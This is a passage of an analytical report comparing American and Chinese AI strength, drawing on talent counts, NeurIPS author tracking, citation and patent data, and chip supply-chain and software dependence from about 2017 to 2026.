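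Ding's index used these numbers. Its shares of the world's AI experts, 26.2 percent for the United States and 13.1 percent for China, are exactly these numbers divided by 300,000. Since the 300,000 also includes professors, students and the staff of large companies, both shares are probably too low, though the two-to-one ratio may be about right for start-ups. The ratio varied greatly by type of work. American start-ups had 31,400 people working on applications and Chinese start-ups had 24,300, but in chips and processors the Americans led by 17,900 to 1,300.

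LinkedIn used a much looser definition and still found very few experts in China. Its July 2017 report counted 1.9 million people with technical skills in AI, 850,000 of them in the United States and just over 50,000 in China (Zhou 2017, *AI talent numbers in China set to rise*).

Element AI, a Montreal start-up, also searched LinkedIn in 2018 but counted only people with PhDs whose profiles mentioned AI as well as a technique such as deep learning and a coding tool such as Python. It found 22,064, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI*. FactorDaily lists 9,010 of them in the United States (41 percent) and 413 in China (2 percent).

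The Chinese figure is far too low, and Element AI acknowledged that its data favoured Western, English-language sources. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) pointed out that the company also had a reason to make experts look scarce, because it sold AI services to businesses that couldn't hire their own. For its next report, Element AI (2019) looked at people who had published at 21 leading AI conferences. BestHub's *Where Are the World's AI Experts?*, a summary of the results, gives China just over 11 percent of the researchers and the United States 46 percent. China's share can't really have risen from 2 to 11 percent in a year, so most of the difference must come from the change of method.

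| Who was counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with technical AI skills (LinkedIn, 2017) | 850,000 | 50,000 | 17 to 1 |
| All employees of AI start-ups (Tencent, 2017) | 78,700 | 39,200 | 2 to 1 |
| PhDs with AI skills on LinkedIn (Element AI, 2018) | 9,010 | 413 | 22 to 1 |
| Authors at 21 conferences (Element AI, 2019) | 46% | 11% | 4 to 1 |

CSET noted that there was "no commonly accepted way to define an 'AI expert'". The right definition depends on what the experts are supposed to do. Of these counts, the start-up count is the closest to a test of Lee's argument about competent engineers. By that count, China was behind, but not far behind in applications. It was much further behind in top scientists. Tencent and BOSS Zhipin profiled 204 leading academics, chosen largely for publishing more than 30 papers at top AI conferences since 2006. The United States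 had 63 percent of them. Thirty-five were ethnically Chinese, but only 12 of those taught at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong.

### Tracing the authors of NeurIPS papers

*The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020), by MacroPolo's Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee, measured talent by looking at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective machine-learning conferences, rather than at LinkedIn profiles. Researchers submitted 6,614 papers for the December 2019 meeting, and the organisers accepted 21.6 percent. Sheehan and Banerjee therefore treated the successful authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

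They drew a random sample covering 675 authors, then looked up where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. They used the country of the first degree as a proxy for nationality, so a Chinese student who took a bachelor's degree in Michigan would count as American. They counted graduate students as working at their universities.

China was the largest source of these researchers: 29 percent had earned their first degrees there, compared with 20 percent in the United States. But 59 percent worked at US institutions and only 11 percent at Chinese ones. In a sample of this size, chance could shift the shares by 2 to 4 percentage points, and perhaps a little more because co-authors often work in the same place, but that is far less than the 48-point gap between US and Chinese institutions.

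Most of the gap came from migration. Among authors with Chinese first degrees, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent in China. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), which analyzes the same data, reports that 88 percent of those who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed to work there, while 10 percent went back to China. China also attracted very few researchers from elsewhere. Authors with Chinese first degrees made up 29 percent of the sample, and Chinese institutions employed 37 percent of them. That is about 11 percent of all authors, the same as the total share at Chinese institutions, so almost everyone in the sample who worked for a Chinese institution had studied in China. At US institutions, about two-thirds had taken their first degree abroad.

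MacroPolo assigned employers to the country of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. This rule doesn't explain why China's share was so small, because the share of Chinese graduates in China was slightly lower when MacroPolo went by where people lived (34 percent, not 37).

### What one conference misses

NeurIPS papers mostly present new methods. Lee's argument was about people like the engineer who makes a payment company's fraud detection work for a billion customers, who may never publish there. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the Tracker, warned that a single conference was necessarily an incomplete measure of talent and that citations, other conferences and programming contests should also count.

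Counting every author equally also hides how much weaker China was at the very top. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo looked separately at the 113 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, about the top 1 percent of submissions. Ten were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at US institutions or were about to join one. Among researchers with other accepted papers, about a quarter were Chinese-born, and a third of those worked for Chinese institutions.

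More recently, counts of papers at the conference may have begun to overstate China's strength in researchers. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many leading American researchers now work in secretive companies. Chinese developers also release more of their models openly, which may encourage them to publish. If American companies have become more secretive since 2019, some of the apparent decline in the American share is due to their researchers publishing less.

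### China's share more than triples

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the think tank's earlier study with authors from the 2022 conference. After MacroPolo closed, The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. The table also takes the number of Chinese graduates at US organisations in 2022 from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and the figure for American first degrees that year from the New York Times's *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*

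| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working for US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share of authors with Chinese first degrees who were in China | 34% | 58% | 68% |
| Share of authors at US institutions with Chinese first degrees | 27% | 38% | 35% |

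China gained because its universities trained more of the authors and because a larger share of those graduates stayed. In 2025, Chinese universities had trained 51 percent of the authors and 68 percent of those graduates had stayed, so about 35 percent of all authors were graduates of Chinese universities working in China. If only a third had stayed, as before, that share would have been about 17 percent.

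The United States meanwhile became more reliant on Chinese graduates, who made up 35 percent of authors at US institutions in 2025, the same share as American graduates. But the figures in the table imply that the share of Chinese graduates working at US institutions fell from 56 percent in 2019 to about 34 percent in 2022 and 22 percent in 2025.

In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that the United States would lose 29 percent of its top researchers if every Chinese-origin researcher there had to return to China. On the 2019 figures, that would have reduced the American share of all top researchers to about 42 percent and raised China's to about 28 percent. MacroPolo found those same shares for 2022, although no such expulsion had taken place.

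The change was slower among the best 2 percent of researchers, for whom MacroPolo still described the United States as "far and away the leading destination" in 2022.

### Eighty-seven stayed

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tested whether researchers returning from America explained China's rise. From the original sample of 675, they identified the 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing their training.

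Sheehan called this result "honestly quite surprising". Since 2018, Chinese researchers had faced visa delays, suspicion of espionage and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

The follow-up measured departures, and its findings are compatible with the rising Chinese share. The 13 people who left made up about 2 percent of the 2019 sample, so departures could explain very little of the 27-point fall in the American share of NeurIPS authors over the same period. Most of the change must have come from newer researchers, and a growing majority of the Chinese ones worked in China.

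NeurIPS also grew, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to roughly 5,000 in 2025, about a quarter of the more than 21,000 submitted. Even if the number of authors per paper did not rise, authorships at US institutions about doubled and those at Chinese institutions rose about thirteenfold. The United States was still gaining researchers as its share fell.

More people also seem to be returning. The Economist found that among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share back in China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because their 100 researchers already had a place at an American institution in 2019 and many had probably settled there, whereas The Economist's sample includes people who finished their degrees later and faced a different choice.

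Closed borders during the pandemic must have contributed to the larger share of researchers staying in China in the 2022 figures, but that share continued to rise after China reopened in 2023. By then Chinese companies and universities offered work on advanced AI that had been hard to find there five or ten years earlier. China also offered returning researchers generous salaries and grants, while American visa rules and cuts to research funding put people off. The conference data can't show how much each of these mattered.

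A few of those who did return were unusually important. Yang Zhilin earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and adapt.

### DeepSeek's researchers

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised its American rivals in January 2025, became the best-known example of home-grown talent. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates when it describes the company's team as "entirely educated in China".

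In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found records for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Eighty had spent time at an American institution, and they were the most cited group on average. Of the 31 people named on all seven papers, only ten had records solely at Chinese institutions. The Economist says that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. Both findings could be right, because a researcher can gain a foreign affiliation through a visiting post or an internship without earning a degree.

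DeepSeek shows that a leading Chinese laboratory could recruit most of its researchers without relying on American universities. The experience some of them had gained in the United States may still have mattered a good deal. Because DeepSeek is a single, exceptional company, we can't infer from its staff where Chinese AI researchers in general were trained.

### What did the 2019 figures support?

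For 2019, the Tracker strongly supported the view that China was less capable in AI than the overtaking claim implied. Many talented people educated in China were doing research that strengthened American universities and companies. NSCAI, despite its alarm, agreed that the United States was ahead in talent.

It was a mistake to treat the outflow of researchers as a lasting weakness, because the supply was growing so fast that China could gain a great deal by keeping more of its graduates. In earlier NeurIPS data, reported in MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), the number of authors with Chinese first degrees rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* (2019) covered the same data, but called the outflow a brain drain and suggested that China's investments might not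 be enough to build long-term leadership.

MacroPolo had also warned in May 2019 that figures on where Chinese researchers worked might be a "lagging indicator", since they reflected decisions people had made years before. When the Tracker came out, Sheehan told the Paulson Institute (2020), MacroPolo's parent organisation, that the American advantage "will disappear" if the United States began closing its doors. By 2025 the American lead in NeurIPS authors had disappeared. Sheehan was right that the advantage was fragile, but better opportunities in China contributed to its loss as well as American restrictions.

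Those who expected China to overtake the United States judged the trend better. In 2020, Allison and Schmidt pointed to China's large number of graduates. The White House's *AI Talent Report* confirmed in January 2025 that China produced more graduates in AI-related subjects than the United States, at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers were growing faster. But a count of graduates couldn't show in 2020 how many would become leading researchers or where they would work.

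Projections from the latest figures carry the same risk. The Economist calculated that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend continues. But China's share of NeurIPS authors rose by only 9 percentage points from 2022 to 2025, after rising by about 17 from 2019 to 2022.

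## Was Chinese AI research as good as it was plentiful?

Nobody disputed that China produced many AI papers. In 2017 Chinese authors contributed to 25 percent of the AI papers in Scopus, a large academic database, and American authors to 17 percent, according to *AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018). Critics of the claim that China was overtaking the United States correctly replied that the average Chinese paper had less influence than the average American one. But China was already close to the United States in the number of highly cited papers, and by one count had passed it. The American lead lasted longer among the most influential papers of all, and in some of the subfields that led to today's language models.

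### How to compare two countries' research

The simplest measure is a count of papers, which gives a forgettable paper the same weight as a breakthrough. The count also depends on the database. CSET's *Counting AI Research* warns that the language of the sources affects the count, and CSET added a major Chinese academic database to its own collection for that reason.

Analysts usually estimate a paper's influence by counting how often later papers cite it. Citation rates vary widely between fields, so they often divide a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A computer vision paper with 20 citations scores 2 if similar papers average 10, and so does a theory paper with 6 citations if similar papers average 3. A country's score is the average of its papers' scores, and a score of 1 matches the world average.

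Because an average can hide a few hundred excellent papers among thousands of weak ones, analysts rank each year's papers by citations and calculate each country's share of the top 10 percent or the top 1 percent. They also count papers accepted at leading conferences. At the AAAI conference in 2018, 268 accepted papers had American authors and 265 had Chinese authors. Reviewers accepted 29 percent of the American submissions and 21 percent of the Chinese ones, so it took about 1,260 Chinese submissions to produce nearly the same number of accepted papers as about 920 American ones.

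Interpreting patents requires similar care. A patent protects an invention only in the territory of the office that grants it, and filing abroad costs extra, so an applicant who files in several countries probably expects the invention to be worth something.

### Citations and patents before 2020

In 2016, American AI authors received 83 percent more citations than the world average. Ding put Chinese papers 15 percent below the average that year, but that figure is doubtful. Shoham and colleagues plotted China's score without stating it, and 0.85, the score that would match Ding's figure, appears in their text only as an example of how to read the scale. They did write that citations of Chinese authors had risen by 44 percent since 2000.

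Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*, a reprint of a Nature article from August 2019, puts Chinese papers above the world average. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* put the American score about 50 percent above the Chinese one. If the American score was still near 1.83, that would make China's about 1.2, whereas a Chinese score of 0.85 would mean the American one was more than twice as high. American papers clearly had more influence on average, but it is uncertain whether Chinese papers fell below the world average.

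The patent figures were worse for China. *Technology Trends 2019*, a report by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, found that China had overtaken the United States in 2014 as the place where applicants first filed the most AI patents. But applicants later filed only 4 percent of the Chinese ones elsewhere, compared with 25 to 63 percent for other patent offices. The share for the United States was at least 32 percent, because applicants filed that many through WIPO's international route alone. China also came last among the five largest offices in the share of its patents that had been granted or cited at least 20 times by later patents.

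WIPO suggested that Chinese applicants might care mainly about their home market, and that many of their patents were too new to have been granted or cited. Chinese filings had grown by 43 percent a year since 2013, so newness is a strong explanation for the gap in grants and citations. It explains much less of the gap in foreign filing, because applicants normally have to decide whether to file abroad within a year or so. The 4 percent figure is good evidence that a count of Chinese patents greatly overstated the number of inventions with value outside China.

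### The Allen Institute's projection

The best-known evidence on the other side came in March 2019 from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, analyzed more than two million AI papers and found that China had passed the United States in the number of papers in 2006, long before the 2017 plan. The American share of the most-cited 10 percent of papers had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5 percent. They projected that China would take the lead in the most-cited 50 percent in 2019, in the top 10 percent in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025.

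To get the later two dates, they drew a straight line through each country's share over the previous five years and extended both lines until they met. The extension was short for the top 10 percent, where the 2018 gap of 2.5 percentage points had to shrink by little more than a point a year to disappear by early 2020. For the top 1 percent, they had to extend five years of data seven years into the future, so small differences in the rate matter a lot. A 14-point gap in 2018, for example, would close in 2025 if it shrank by 2 points a year, in 2028 at 1.5 points a year, and in 2023 at 3 points.

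The last point on each line was also the least certain, because Cady and Etzioni used a copy of the database from 21 February 2019, when papers from 2018 were between two and fourteen months old and had gathered few citations. They also assigned papers to countries roughly, counting any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, even if it was a British or Japanese company. Only 5.2 percent of the American papers had a .com affiliation, so misclassifying foreign companies could have inflated the American share by about 1.5 points at most, enough to shift the 2020 date by a year or so.

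MIT Technology Review's headline, *China may overtake the US with the best AI research*, went further than the study. Being in the top 10 percent for citations is a generous definition of "the best", and Cady and Etzioni themselves wrote that the United States was firmly ahead in best-paper awards.

### What happened to the three dates?

| Papers counted | Projected Chinese lead | What later data show |
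|---|---|---|
| Top 50 percent | 2019 | Almost certainly happened, but without a direct count |
| Top 10 percent | 2020 | China ahead from 2016 in CSET's data |
| Top 5 percent | No projection | Level in 2019 in CSET's data |
| Top 1 percent | 2025 | No comparable series |
| Top 100 papers | No projection | United States 46, China 41 in 2024 |

China overtook the United States in the top 10 percent earlier than projected, according to CSET. In an update that ran to 2021, CSET found that China's share had already exceeded the American one in 2016, two years before Cady and Etzioni's data ended. CSET drew on six sources, including the Chinese-language one, and used trained software to identify AI papers. The Allen Institute's next study, in May 2021, was titled *China is closing in on the US in AI research*, which suggests that China was still behind in the institute's data.

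China very likely led in the top half too, because a country with more papers overall and more in the top tenth would have fewer in the top half only if its papers had a very unusual distribution.

The 2025 date is much harder to check. In September 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited (top 1%)* (2021) asked forecasters to predict that ratio over the next three years. The organisers later voided the question because the dataset was not available from 2022 onwards. In any case, papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations.

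China started far behind the United States in the top 1 percent of papers. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, credited each paper from 2000 to 2018 to the country of its last author, normally the head of the laboratory. The United States had 43.9 percent of the top 1 percent and China 10.9 percent, although China's share was rising. This method also changes the result for the total number of papers. Cady and Etzioni had credited a paper to China if any of its authors worked there. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues used the same database but found that China caught up only in 2010 and then slipped slightly behind again.

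Conference papers show the same trend as citations. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (2022) covers 13 leading AI conferences, where China's share of papers rose from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent. These figures are useful support for the citation data because they depend on reviewers' judgement rather than on citations. They also show a clear American lead in 2019, when the two countries were level in the top 5 percent of papers by citations.

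### What were the best papers about?

In the same study, CSET grouped papers that cited one another into clusters and looked for clusters with an unusually large share of each country's best work. China's clusters were about general-purpose computer vision and uses of AI in surveillance and industry. The American clusters included new deep learning methods, such as transformers and deep reinforcement learning, and AI ethics and safety. A transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Deep reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, which is how AlphaGo improved its play.

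This difference mattered because a count treats every paper above the threshold alike. A paper on following pedestrians from one camera to the next may collect hundreds of citations from people working on that problem. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, changed how people worked on language, images and much else, but it also counts as one highly cited paper. China could therefore match the American total while its researchers still relied on methods that others had invented. This was a small handicap if Lee was right about the age of implementation, but the American clusters were more valuable if important new methods were still to come.

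Some Chinese scientists agreed that their country was weak here. Three researchers quoted by CSET wrote in 2021 that "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies are lacking". Zheng Nanning, who directs an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, told Nature in 2019 that China might need five to ten years to match American and British work on fundamental theories and algorithms.

The evidence on originality is more mixed than these remarks suggest. AlShebli and colleagues scored papers for novelty by checking whether their references combined journals that authors seldom cite together. China had 20.3 percent of the most novel 1 percent of papers, close to the United States' 23.2 percent. But an unusual combination of references is only a weak sign that a paper contains an idea others will adopt.

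Computer vision includes plenty of basic research, and the two countries' specialities differed partly for reasons other than ability. Some American researchers had stopped working on tracking people because of criticism over the misuse of biometric data.

Analysts still disagree about which country led in the most foundational subfields. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found that China had more highly cited AI papers overall, but that the United States had more in machine learning and in natural language processing, the branch that deals with human language. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, put China ahead in machine learning and found the two about level in natural language processing. Both organizations used the top 10 percent of papers from the same five years, but they used different databases and differed in how they identified relevant papers, ranked citations and credited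 joint work. For a paper with one American and three Chinese authors, CSET would add one to each country's total, while the Australian method would give China three-quarters of the credit.

### Do citations measure quality?

People tend to cite researchers they know, many of whom work in the same country. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, measured this at NeurIPS. From 9,460 papers from 2012 to 2021, they removed those without usable author information, those from big company laboratories and those with authors in more than one region, which left 1,792. Chinese papers made up 34 percent of these but received only 9 percent of the citations in American papers. American papers made up 60 percent and received 34 percent of the citations in Chinese papers.

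Those gaps exaggerate the neglect, because the papers also cited older work from outside the conference, and China had published less of it. The comparison with Europe is more convincing, because the set contained about six times as many Chinese papers as European ones, yet American authors cited European papers more often. Zhao and colleagues had to discard 43 percent of the original papers for lack of author information, and they warn that the discarded papers were probably not typical. The database that supplied this information belongs to a Chinese company, so the set probably contains too many Chinese papers.

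These habits can distort China's score in both directions. If Americans overlook good Chinese work, citations understate its quality. A report in the NSCAI's own files, EPIC's *AI Research Trends Report* (2020), suggested something similar when it said that China's low citation impact might reflect regional rather than global reach. (EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the files through a freedom-of-information request.)

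But a fast-growing research community can raise its citation counts without writing better papers. Suppose every paper cites ten papers from the same country published the year before. If a country's output grows from 100 papers to 130, last year's 100 papers receive 1,300 citations, or 13 each. If output grows only to 105, they receive 10.5 each. China's output grew faster than America's for most of this period, so some of the rise in its citations probably came from growth alone. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Deep Forests, a method from Nanjing University whose paper had more than 600 citations, mostly from China.

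In CSET's 2022 study, even highly cited Chinese papers received most of their citations from within China, and 35 percent from abroad. The number of foreign citations was rising steadily, but American papers still received more of them.

Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers do not change which country had more highly cited AI papers, because CSET counts them in both countries' totals. In 2019 they made up 24 percent of each total. In 2021 they made up 28 percent of the American total and about 17 percent of the Chinese one. Since these are the same papers, China must have had about 1.6 times as many highly cited papers as the United States that year. Without the joint papers, the ratio rises to about 1.9, so American co-authors do not explain China's lead in that count.

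Working together does seem to have helped. AlShebli and colleagues matched joint papers with others from the same year that had the same team size and a last author at the same institution. Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than their matches throughout 2005 to 2018, while American-led papers with Chinese co-authors did so only in the last four years. This could be because researchers drop weak projects sooner when they work across many time zones, but joint papers by Canadian and South Korean teams, who face a similar time difference, showed no such gain. Joint papers may instead reach two groups of readers who otherwise pay each other little attention, in which case the extra citations would reflect reach more than quality.

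Citation counts, like the figures on where researchers worked, lag behind events. Citations take years to build up, so Cady and Etzioni thought their results might understate China's rise.

### The figures in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has China ahead in both volume and total citations. For 2024 it gives these shares of the world's English-language AI papers in computer science:

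| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 17.8% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations | 20.6% | 19.5% | 12.6% |

The shares look low because the database could not assign 39 percent of the papers to any country, so they are not comparable with the 2017 figures from Scopus. Citations per paper are a rough measure of average influence. The average American paper still received about 50 percent more citations than the average Chinese one, the same advantage that Stanford HAI reported in 2019. The two reports used different databases, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it suggests that China took the lead in total citations mostly by publishing more, while the standing of American papers rose just as fast.

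The United States' lead over China has nearly disappeared among the most-cited AI papers. Of the 100 most-cited papers from 2021, the United States had 64 and China had 33. For 2024, the figures were 46 and 41. These 100 papers are about 0.04 percent of a year's output, a far stricter test than the top 1 percent. The totals overlap because each country gets full credit for a joint paper. Stanford HAI also counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, whereas Cady and Etzioni treated it as part of China. If six or more of those 15 had no mainland authors, China and Hong Kong together were already ahead of the United States. The 2024 papers are still gathering citations, so the countries' ranking may change.

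The gap between volume and influence is wider for patents. China received 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12 percent, but American patents accounted for 52 percent of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, and Chinese patents for 30 percent. Stanford HAI contrasts the 52 percent with the 12 percent, which exaggerates the gap because the citations cover fifteen years of patents, and the United States received 43 percent of grants as recently as 2015. Comparing patents of the same age is fairer. Ten years after publication, 19 percent of American patents had no citations, against 44 percent of Chinese ones.

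Company secrecy affects counts of NeurIPS authors, and it probably makes citations understate American work too. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, although they built more than 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2025.

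## How dependent was Chinese AI on foreign chips and software?

Around 2020, Chinese companies needed foreign help at nearly every step to make a leading AI chip. This was the strongest evidence that China was weaker in AI than the overtaking claim implied, but it showed vulnerability more than present weakness. As long as Chinese companies could buy processors from Nvidia, the American firm whose chips dominate AI training, they could train their systems on much the same hardware as their American rivals.

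American companies also depended on foreign factories. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made 92 percent of the most advanced chips designed by American firms. But China's foreign suppliers, like America's, were in countries friendly to the United States. Washington could hope to persuade those governments to cut off supplies to China, and Beijing had no comparable influence over them.

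### How a chip is made

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a CSET study by Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), reports that making one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings. Engineers first decide what the chip should do and draw up a layout of its transistors, the tiny switches that perform the calculations. A modern chip has billions of transistors, so the engineers need design software to place and connect them. They also license ready-made parts of designs from companies such as Britain's Arm.

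A factory, or fab, then builds the chip in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the wafer and polish it flat for the next layer. Finally, workers cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and put them in protective packages.

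The industry names each generation of this process in nanometres (nm). The numbers no longer measure any one part of the chip, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. In 2020 the newest generation was 5 nm.

Khan and colleagues estimated each country's share of the market in 2019 by where companies had their headquarters:

| Step or input | Largest shares | China |
|---|---|---|
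| Design software | United States 96% | Under 1% |
| Licensed designs | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Wafers | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Equipment for fabs | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Chip design | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Fabrication | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |
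| **Whole chain, by value** | United States 39%, South Korea 16% | **6%** |

A small market share is not always a serious weakness, because a company may be able to switch suppliers or learn to make the product itself. Khan and colleagues therefore looked for chokepoints, items that advanced chip production requires and that only the United States and its allies could supply. They found the most severe ones in equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to mass-produce 5 nm chips, and the Dutch government had declined to renew its licence to ship one to China. ASML and Japan's Nikon were the only sellers of the older machines that could mass-produce chips at 90 nm or below.

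China had plenty of chip factories. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) found that Chinese companies owned 15.2 percent of the world's capacity, but only 3 percent when advanced production was given more weight. SMIC, the most advanced Chinese manufacturer, had recently started making 14 nm chips. Khan and Flynn put its share of world capacity at 16 nm or smaller at 2.6 percent, but warned that much of this existed only in SMIC's plans. Nine months later, Khan and colleagues counted 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2 percent of the capacity for logic chips (those that calculate rather than store data).

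Chinese companies were closer to the leaders in designing chips, at least those made only for AI. The usual chip for training AI is the graphics processor (GPU), and the two American suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, had almost no Chinese competition. China's only significant GPU company, Jingjia Micro, sold $36 million worth in 2019, largely to military customers, and used a 28 nm process. But some Chinese firms designed chips only for AI, which are often easier to design than GPUs. Khan and colleagues rated one of these, Huawei's Ascend 910, as competitive with the leading firms' products.

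The Ascend 910 also shows that a good chip design was of little use without a factory able to make it. TSMC made the chip on a 7 nm process that no Chinese company then had. When new American rules took effect in September 2020, TSMC had to stop producing for Huawei, and Huawei could not simply take the design to a Chinese factory.

### Why not use older chips?

CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, examined what it would cost a developer to make up for using older chips by using more of them, as might be possible if China could make 28 nm chips by the million. In one comparison, they estimated what TSMC would charge in 2020 for the same number of transistors on different processes. TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduces part of the calculation. The third column here is the price of a wafer divided by the price of a chip.

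| Process | Price per wafer | Chips per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | 22 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16 nm wafer but holds about six times as many chips, because the transistors are smaller. Each 16 nm chip therefore costs 39 percent more than a 5 nm chip, which is a modest difference. A 5 nm chip is no cheaper than a 7 nm chip.

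Older chips cost more to run than to buy. Their larger transistors are slower and use more electricity for each calculation, and a data centre may run its chips day and night for years. Counting manufacture and three years of use, Khan (2020) concluded in *Why AI Chips Matter* that state-of-the-art chips were at least ten times more cost-effective than similar chips made with old technology. CSET estimated that training a leading AI system could cost as much as $100 million. On chips ten times less cost-effective, the same training would cost $1 billion and take longer unless the developer bought many more chips.

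However, Khan counted everything at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so the tenfold penalty did not apply to SMIC's 14 nm process. SMIC's main problem was that it could make very few 14 nm chips and that too many of them were faulty.

Scotten Jones, whose company sells its own cost models to the chip industry, argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that CSET's wafer prices in the table were too low for old 90 nm technology and too high for 5 nm. He objected that CSET had applied the same ratio of costs and profits to every process and had spread the cost of equipment over time in a way that did not match TSMC's accounts. If he was right, correcting the errors would make old chips look more expensive and new ones cheaper, which would strengthen CSET's conclusion.

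Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, although the price of a chip rose from $5,700 to $34,000. Part of that gain came from better design, so good design can make up for some of the disadvantage of an older manufacturing process. But designers with access to the newest process can use the same ideas.

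### Dependence on American software

Chinese developers also relied on American software. They built neural networks with frameworks, collections of ready-made code for defining a network, training it and running it on a chip. The two most popular were Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. A 2018 Chinese government paper found that 66 percent of open-source AI software had its main developers in the United States, and only 13 percent had them in China.

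Those percentages measure who wrote the software, not who could use it. Open-source code is free for anyone to copy and change, so a Chinese company that had downloaded TensorFlow could keep using it whatever Google or Washington decided. Counting projects also gives a small tool the same weight as a framework with millions of users. The American share therefore overstates how easily the United States could have cut China off, although it may understate how much American companies set the direction of the field.

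Relying on foreign software still carried some risk. In 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share most open-source code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Chinese companies had already started to build alternatives to foreign AI frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei made MindSpore open source in 2020. But it was hard to persuade people to switch, because researchers publish their code for the framework that most other researchers use.

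Software that worked only with particular hardware was harder to replace. Nvidia's CUDA, which lets programmers run general calculations on its GPUs, does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips. An engineer who switched to Ascend had to adapt programs and find new errors, even if the chip was fast enough. MacroPolo suggested that Google's TensorFlow software might eventually matter more than the AI chip Google had designed for its own data centres.

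China was most exposed in chip-design software. American companies sold this software under licence and updated it for each new manufacturing process, so an old copy would gradually become less useful. In 2020 Khan and Mann found that Chinese AI chip designers depended on this American software.

### What Chinese experts said

Chinese experts made many of the same points in public, particularly after the ZTE affair. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, for breaking a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations because it couldn't get American parts. Washington lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

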